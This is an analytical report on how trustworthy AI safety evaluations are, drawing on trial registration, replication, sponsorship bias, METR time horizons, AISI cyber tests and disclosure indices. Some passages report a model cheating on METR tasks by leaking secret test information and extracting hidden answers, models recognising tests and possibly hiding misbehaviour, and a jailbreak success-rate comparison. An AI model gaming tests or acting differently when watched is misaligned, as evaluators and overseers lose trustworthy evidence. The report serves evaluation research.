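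*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication.

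Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the old rate. The earlier researchers had that freedom, since seven of their 30 papers did not specify a main outcome.

But this is a before-and-after comparison. No one assigned trials to register or not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The use of placebos changed little (60% of trials before, 64% after). Company involvement was very common in the later trials, but it would be expected to produce more positive results. They took two other explanations more seriously. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra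 benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. They concluded that their design could not show cause and effect.

Their list of trials suggests two further reasons for caution. First, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only about four of the later ones, had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the risk of a heart attack or death. This difference can't fully explain the fall in the success rate, which still dropped from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21 among the remaining trials. Second, twelve of the later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they can't have registered before they started. Registration may have limited what their authors could report, but it did not shape the original designs.

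In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A rate of 96% is hard to believe for unfiltered research. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of studies would succeed. A success rate of 44% would be expected if about half of the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44).

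Scheel and colleagues did not assign papers at random either, and researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt. The team therefore claimed only that less publication bias and fewer false positives were a plausible part of the explanation. Still, the heart trials and the psychology papers have different weaknesses and point in the same direction, so registration probably reduces selective reporting, though it is uncertain by how much.

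### Repeating a hundred psychology studies

Registration applies to new studies. Someone has to repeat published studies to find out how far to trust them. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Its teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered the plans publicly. Each team chose from a small pool of articles, so the sample was only roughly random.

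Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results. Only 36% of the replications did, and their average effect was half as large (a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.40). The success rate depended on how it was measured. The teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. In 47% of cases, the original effect lay within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data. When the researchers combined the old and new data, 68% of effects were significant, but this assumes that the original results were unbiased.

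Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, replied that the article contained three statistical errors and that the data were consistent with reproducibility being "quite high". They argued, among other things, that when the original authors had not endorsed a replication beforehand, departures from the original methods had biased it towards failure. The blogger deevybee (2018) objected that authors can have other reasons for not endorsing a plan, and that the count of unendorsed plans included cases where the original authors had not answered.

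The dispute also concerned the 47% of original effects that fell inside the replication's 95% interval. Lakens (2016) thought that using this measure had probably been a mistake, because it has no reliable benchmark and is very easy to misinterpret. Even if all the findings were true and neither study was biased, the expected figure would be below 95%, because the original estimate has its own error. It would be about 83% if both studies were the same size, and about 62% if the original had a quarter as many participants as the replication. Another flaw is that a smaller replication is more likely to count as a success, because its interval is wider.

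Members of the project replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016) that optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were both possible and neither was yet warranted. Gilbert and his co-authors welcomed this in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* as agreement that there were no grounds for pessimism, although the project's members had also said that optimism was not yet warranted.

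So even a well-run replication may not settle an argument if the two sides have not agreed beforehand on what would count as success. In this case they could at least argue from the evidence, because the project had archived its materials and data publicly. The Open Science Collaboration contrasted this with two industrial laboratories that had reported replicating only 11% and 25% of landmark findings in cell biology. The laboratories published no details of the studies or methods, so no one could work out why the rates were so low. If AI evaluators keep their tests secret, readers may likewise be unable to explain the results.

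### Who paid for the study

There is much more medical evidence on funding than there is evidence on auditors, but none of it comes from randomly assigning sponsors. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

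The review reports risk ratios, which here measure how much more often something happened in company-sponsored studies than in other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
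| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

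Company-sponsored trials may get better results because companies pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. That does not explain why the conclusions in company-sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Animal research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, shows a sharper gap between results and conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies without company money, yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance. For a reader with limited time, a sponsored study's tables are probably a better guide than its summary.

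The usual quality checks did not detect the problem. Cochrane found that company-sponsored studies and other studies did not differ in how they randomised patients or in selective reporting of outcomes, and that the company-sponsored studies were more often satisfactorily blinded. This fits Holman and Bruner's argument that funding can bias a field even when its researchers are honest. It also suggests that a checklist of good methods can't replace independence from sponsors.

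### What carries over to AI

An AI model is easier to check than a chimney in one respect, because a saved checkpoint stays the same, while emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a backcheck. If the developer keeps the checkpoint and the test settings, a second team can repeat a random fifth of the tests and compare scores. These backchecks would catch invented or careless results, but they would not catch a bad test. The law in Gujarat limited the pollutants themselves, so an accurate reading settled whether a plant complied, but an accurate score on a virology test does not settle whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

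Backchecks of AI evaluations also have to happen quickly, because a test can soon stop being useful. Methods for measuring suspended particles last for decades, but models solved AISI's Zero Energy test the first time it was used. Access is also harder. The engineering colleges could take their own readings at the plant, while an evaluator normally has to use the developer's computers to test a closed model. The developer can therefore decide which version the backcheckers see and for how long. A Gujarat-style system for AI would need to give evaluators a legal right of access as well as independent pay.

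Another difference is that there are few frontier AI developers. Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of potential clients and could lose one without great harm, but an AI evaluator who offends one frontier developer may lose a large part of its work. This makes it more important that someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, but random assignment is less effective when the same few organisations keep working together. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year for complex settings of this kind.

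Registration needs less adaptation, because a developer can publish a list of planned tests even when there is no true value to check the results against. But private runs of an AI test are easy to hide, unlike a heart trial that costs more than $500,000 a year. A registry for AI would therefore have to cover every run on a release candidate, perhaps with logs that an outsider can inspect.

An AI developer that wants to release a model usually hopes its tests will find no danger, whereas drug researchers usually hope to find an effect. In the large heart trials, null results became more common once registration began, perhaps partly because reporting became more honest. But in AI safety, a null result may just mean that the test was weak. A test with a 20% chance of detecting a real danger will usually miss it, even if the developer registered everything properly. AI evaluators should therefore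 register the main outcome, how much elicitation they will do, and the smallest effect their test could reliably detect.

Developers' money probably biases AI evaluations in the same direction as sponsorship biases medical studies, since the incentive is similar, but the medical ratio of 1.27 can't be assumed to hold for system cards. A direct experiment would be difficult because there are so few developers, and even 473 plants were not enough to separate the effects of the four changes in Gujarat. Randomising individual tests would be more practical. For each release, a regulator could randomly assign some tests to evaluators chosen by the developer and the rest to evaluators chosen by the regulator, then have a third team repeat a sample from both groups. A few releases with dozens of tests each might be enough to show whether letting the developer choose the evaluator makes the scores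 less accurate.

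## Measurement studies: whether AI evaluations are valid and repeatable

Comparing evaluators' scores is only useful if the scores are stable and meaningful. Researchers have investigated this by rerunning AI tests, reanalysing the data and studying the tests' design. There are four separate questions: whether the same team gets the same score again, whether a different team gets it, whether the score measures the risk it is said to measure, and whether a model behaves in use as it did in the test.

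### Ten attempts at one network

Before Zero Energy, AISI used a less well-defended simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quoted AISI's finding that a newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10.

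The success rate doubled, but chance can strongly affect a result based on ten attempts. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for several results, including two hypothetical ones in which AISI made 40 attempts and saw the same proportions.

| Successful attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% |
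| 24 of 40 | 45% to 74% |

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap widely, but intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of those nine successes 18% of the time by luck. These runs alone therefore do not establish an improvement. About 40 attempts per version would have given AISI a good chance of detecting a difference this large, but in April it was already allowing up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attempt.

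Other results make it more likely that the newer checkpoint is an improvement. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that no model had passed it before. AISI also counts the steps a model completes, which gives more information about each attempt than a pass or a fail. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

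The top row of the table matters most for safety claims because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate above 25%, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

More attempts at one network would still reveal little about other networks. METR found something similar with GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few runs often show whether a model can do a given task, and after that an evaluator learns more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

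### METR's corrections to its own measure

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives a model 228 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. If a task takes a human t hours, METR's formula for the model's chance of success is equivalent to

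p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, a model has a 50% chance at a 12-hour task but reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Those values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, so a headline figure of 12 hours does not mean that anyone can rely on the model for 12-hour tasks.

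When METR fitted this curve, it mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve means a longer 50% time horizon, and removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, about a year after it published its first time horizons. It did not say who noticed the problem, but it listed the correction in the public update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it also links to its analysis code and raw data.

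In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry then looked for other weak points. He concentrated on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% time horizon at the time, and recalculated that horizon under different assumptions.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
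| Rough correction for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, giving Opus 4.6 extra successes lowers its score from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the formula can only fit these failures with a shallow curve, which then stays too high for long tasks. Barry suspected that the score dropped on private tasks only because a handful of tasks can move the result so much. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

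The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest. Barry calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Most of his alternative analyses gave results inside METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. He thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

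Because the data are public, people outside METR have done similar work. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for models in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* criticised the overlap between the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its author considered Sonnet, released 15 months later, clearly better. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data with a different statistical model. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that he had built a similar model and agreed with how the post calculated 80% time horizons.

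This is the kind of criticism that Longino asked for. The time horizons are still imprecise, but readers can find out how imprecise they are, which they can't do for most scores in a system card. The corrections may arrive too late to matter much. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models solved almost all of the enlarged set of tasks, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

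### The same test in several countries

Reanalysing one team's data can expose a bad calculation, but finding a fault in how the team ran the test requires somebody else to run it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a natural place to try this because it brings together government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

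In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it invents facts when answering from a supplied text. Although the institutes used the same model and topics, they reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The exercises were partly replications and partly practice, and they were more useful for finding out which details an evaluator has to write down than for deciding whether a particular model was safe.

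Many of those details appear in the network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, for example because of how a provider groups requests. Two companies that host the same open model may serve versions with different abilities, since some compress the model to save money or limit how much text it can take in. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all settings, and to keep complete logs of what the model and any automated grader wrote. Without these records, two institutes that get different scores cannot find out why.

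The most useful distinction in the guidance is between producing answers and grading them. NAAIMES thinks evaluators should always grade in the same way but sometimes let the prompts differ. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so identical prompts can understate what the second model can do. Two institutes can both follow this advice and still get different scores if one wants to compare models under equal conditions and the other wants to find each model's limit. Each has to say which it was trying to do.

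NAAIMES also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that supply the final score, calling this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. If only 25 questions count, the interval widens to between 41% and 77%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can reserve far more for the final score. However, dangerous-capability tests are often small because experts have to write the questions.

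NAAIMES also suggests detecting a faulty setup by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This will catch real errors, such as a badly compressed model. But an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the two scores disagree will tend to end up near the developer's number, and their agreement will then add little evidence, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another. Evaluators could reduce this bias by running the same checks when the scores agree and by settling the whole plan beforehand. NAAIMES does list pre-registration as a best practice, which includes approving draft reports before anyone connects the model to be tested.

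The document covers only existing tests with automatic grading. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. This scope excludes The Last Ones and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, which are closer to the risks that worry governments than a multiple-choice test is. AISI said in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network would next pay particular attention to agents.

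If ten institutes adopt the same prompts, grader and software, their scores become easier to compare, but their mistakes also become more alike. Unanimous results would then provide little more evidence than a single result, as happened with the evaluators who shared a blind spot. The network would do better to agree on a few common tests and have each institute add some that it designed separately.

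### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mainly on how it treated cheating (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

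| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Running the tasks again would not solve the problem, because the figures differ mostly in what they count as success. Stealing the answer does not show that Sol can do a long engineering job properly, though a successful exploit is evidence of a skill that matters to someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions. Counting every cheat as a failure could understate Sol's ability, because it may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which is why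 that interval is so wide.

METR nevertheless concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests less on METR's own test than a reader would expect from an outside evaluation. METR's report was clear about this. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure from its standard method, outsiders could not have known how fragile it was.

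### What benchmark designers can show

Problems of this kind are widespread in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks introduced in papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The team used keywords and an AI screen to narrow down 46,114 papers, then divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers, who made the final selection.

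Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others often can't tell whether one model really did better than another or the difference was due to chance.

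Choosing questions for convenience also causes problems. Designers relied entirely on easily obtained questions in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues gave the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on it therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

These percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers reached only moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. But whoever uses the score has to show that it is valid, and in nearly half of these papers there is no argument for validity to cite. The review did not cover the private tests that developers and governments run.

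Researchers can also check validity from the scores. If two virology tests measure the same skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on both should correlate less with scores on a test of something else, such as arithmetic. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to 56 AI benchmarks. The second check is especially demanding for AI because a larger model is often better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests may rise together merely because both measure how advanced the model is.

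### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers and evaluators also test safeguards by attacking them, and often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model ends up answering. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for concluding that a model with a rate of 20% is safer than one with a rate of 40%. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

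One published paper's comparison failed the first condition. The paper introduced a jailbreak (a technique for making a model answer requests it should refuse) and reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts, compared with 31% for an established one. But the new method got 392 responses per prompt, of which the most promising was used, while the old method got only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

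Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. For a single response, the success rate stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, which partly contradicts the original claim that certain settings make models more vulnerable. The large gains came from taking many responses at settings that made them more varied. In another test, they asked each harmful question 50 times without a jailbreak and got at least one success on 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study achieved 88% on the same model, although that study used a different automated judge.

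Counting the best of many tries is the better measure for a determined attacker, who can keep asking, while a single try is closer to what an ordinary user would see. An evaluator can't compare a score from one method with a score from the other and attribute the difference to safety.

The second condition can fail because the prompts are not really harmful. One study listed "political activities" as a forbidden category under OpenAI's policy and found that attacks in that category often succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues read the category's ten prompts and thought that answering would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Another supposedly harmful prompt in the study asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so the score counts a useful answer as a security failure.

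Automated judges cause a less visible problem, because a judge that is equally accurate on two equally vulnerable models can still make one look much less safe. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each model, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%.

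One research team noticed that its judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a careful standard for each model separately, rather than relying on a single accuracy figure. Published logs were too coarse for them to reanalyse the old results, so they had to run new experiments. Keeping full logs, as NAAIMES advises, would have saved them some of that work.

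### From the test to ordinary use

Even a valid measurement describes a model only under test conditions. AISI's networks had no human defenders, lacked some common security software, and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI rightly concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to a network. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Failures need the same caution. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provided almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

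METR acknowledges that its tasks also differ from ordinary work. They come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR compares the people who supplied the human times to new hires or freelancers, because they had no background knowledge of the project. The models did substantially worse when METR graded whole pieces of work instead of using automatic scores. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human times came from a very small and biased sample of people.

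These faults bias scores in different directions. Clean tasks and missing defenders probably make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. A limited token budget makes it look less capable, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further on its networks with more than 100 million tokens. If an institution reports only the score, readers can't tell which error is larger.

### Models that recognise a test

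A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the study's human readers and 50% for guessing. Those models are more than a year old, and their successors may well be better at it. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

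The study measured only whether models recognise a test, and did not measure whether they change their behaviour when they do. A model that often recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere, so evaluators have to find out whether it does.

Repeating a test reduces random error, but it does not remove the bias that arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Suppose a model disobeys instructions in 20% of ordinary uses but in only 2% of cases where it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 3.4% to 4.2%, which is narrow but far below the 20% rate in ordinary use. Ten institutes running the same test would all get similar results, because every run has the same bias.

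An evaluator could try discarding the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. Suppose that in this example the model does so in half of the runs where it recognises a test. The measured rate would still be far too low, at about 5.3%, because the other half of those runs would remain in the data. NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this silent awareness as an open line of research. For now it advises evaluators to report any awareness the model expresses and to discuss how this could affect the result.

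Evaluators could check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by comparing its behaviour in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that closely resembles ordinary use. A difference would be a warning that test results may not reflect ordinary behaviour. If there is no difference, either the model behaves consistently or it recognised both versions as tests. Developers can also look at real use, where a model is less likely to detect signs of a test.

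METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents, and might therefore detect something worse. But METR also said that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A cleaner test result would therefore not necessarily be good news. METR thought that a traditional test before release could not establish whether a model was learning to evade monitoring, and that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

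## Document studies: what developers disclose about their safety tests

METR published all three of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could see how much the result depended on its treatment of cheating. Developers mostly decide how much of this detail to include in their own documents, although some laws now require parts of it. Researchers have measured what developers disclose by scoring their system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks against a fixed checklist.

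This method needs no access to the model, and anyone who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it. But researchers can score only what a developer wrote, so a company that tests carefully and writes little will get a low score, and one that makes detailed promises will get a high score even if it breaks them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026) that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

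### A hundred questions for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index first published in 2023, gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and tests; and 36 cover how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

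The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, followed by the business software company Writer with 72. Anthropic got 46 (one passage in the paper gives 43, which is inconsistent with the average), Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The table shows the lowest-scoring subjects and three related to safety tests.

| Subject | Average share of available points |
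|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Products, customers and other signs of impact | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks and risk tests | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% |
| Capabilities and capability tests | 40% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. Only IBM did this for a risk test, and no company did it for a test of its safeguards. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model scored well partly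 because it had memorized answers.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The project's official page lists "Companies score worse this year" as its first finding, but the 2025 edition was also the first to change the indicators (Stanford University, 2025). The team wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and kept only nine unchanged. It deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list those it specifically trained for. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted reports, but only seven of the 13 in the 2025 edition did.

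The 17-point fall therefore does not show that companies became 17 points more secretive. Individual cases are better evidence that disclosure declined. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index also partly measures how much effort companies put into it. Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft score, and during the exchange that followed, the average rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

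Because every indicator counts equally, a company gets as much credit for disclosing its water consumption as for testing its model for dangerous abilities. Two groups of five indicators cover the model's risks and the safeguards in the model itself. On those ten, IBM has nine points, Anthropic and OpenAI have seven each, Writer has four, Google has three and xAI has none. Adding a third group of five, on safeguards for the products and customers that use the model, would not change this order. OpenAI leads Writer on these indicators but trails it by 37 points overall. For a government worried about weapons, these ten indicators are useful and the total is of little use. IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build, however, so IBM could probably publish its tests with less danger than a frontier developer could.

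### Marking the promises

Stelling and colleagues, a team at the risk-management group SaferAI, graded what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks, not the results. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, grouped into four equally weighted parts. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and took off marks for phrases such as "we may consider".

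The median framework scored 18%. The table shows six of the 12.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

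These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. Still, most companies could score much higher without inventing anything, since copying the best existing answer to every criterion would earn 54%.

One criterion covers whether outsiders will replicate a company's tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25%, the two highest marks. On the team's scale, 25% means that a company's framework partially addresses the subject, with few details. Both companies left outside involvement to their own discretion. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its test plans or contribute to them. All 12 scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

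Document studies are particularly good at detecting changes in wording. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to having outside teams attack its safeguards. By August that commitment was gone, and xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues could see that the promise had weakened, but not whether xAI's practice had changed. Their marks for Anthropic are also dated, because they used the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation of the change.

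### How much the weights decide

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance, which is a quarter of the total. Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance but averages 29.3% on the other three parts, compared with OpenAI's 32.7%. If governance has a weight of g and the other three parts share the rest equally, the two totals are equal when 14g = 3.33(1 − g), which gives a g of about 0.19. OpenAI comes first if governance counts for less than about 19%.

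Small differences in judgement matter just as much. If all 65 criteria carried the same weight, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would reverse the order of the top two. One researcher did the initial marking for three parts and another did it for governance, then two colleagues reviewed everything. That is a weaker check than having two people score every item independently, as Wan's team did. However, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 marks, so a company that disagrees can dispute particular sentences.

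Third place also depends on what is counted. Without the governance part, G42 falls from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which the team disclosed in a footnote. G42 has a formal risk committee and promises yearly external audits, so the drop isn't evidence of favouritism, but its mark calls for more caution than the others.

Other results hold under almost any weighting. OpenAI stays ahead of every company except Anthropic unless governance makes up more than about 81% of the total. No company reaches 50% under any weighting, because the highest score on any of the four parts is Anthropic's 49%. The finding that all these frameworks are thin is therefore much more secure than the ranking.

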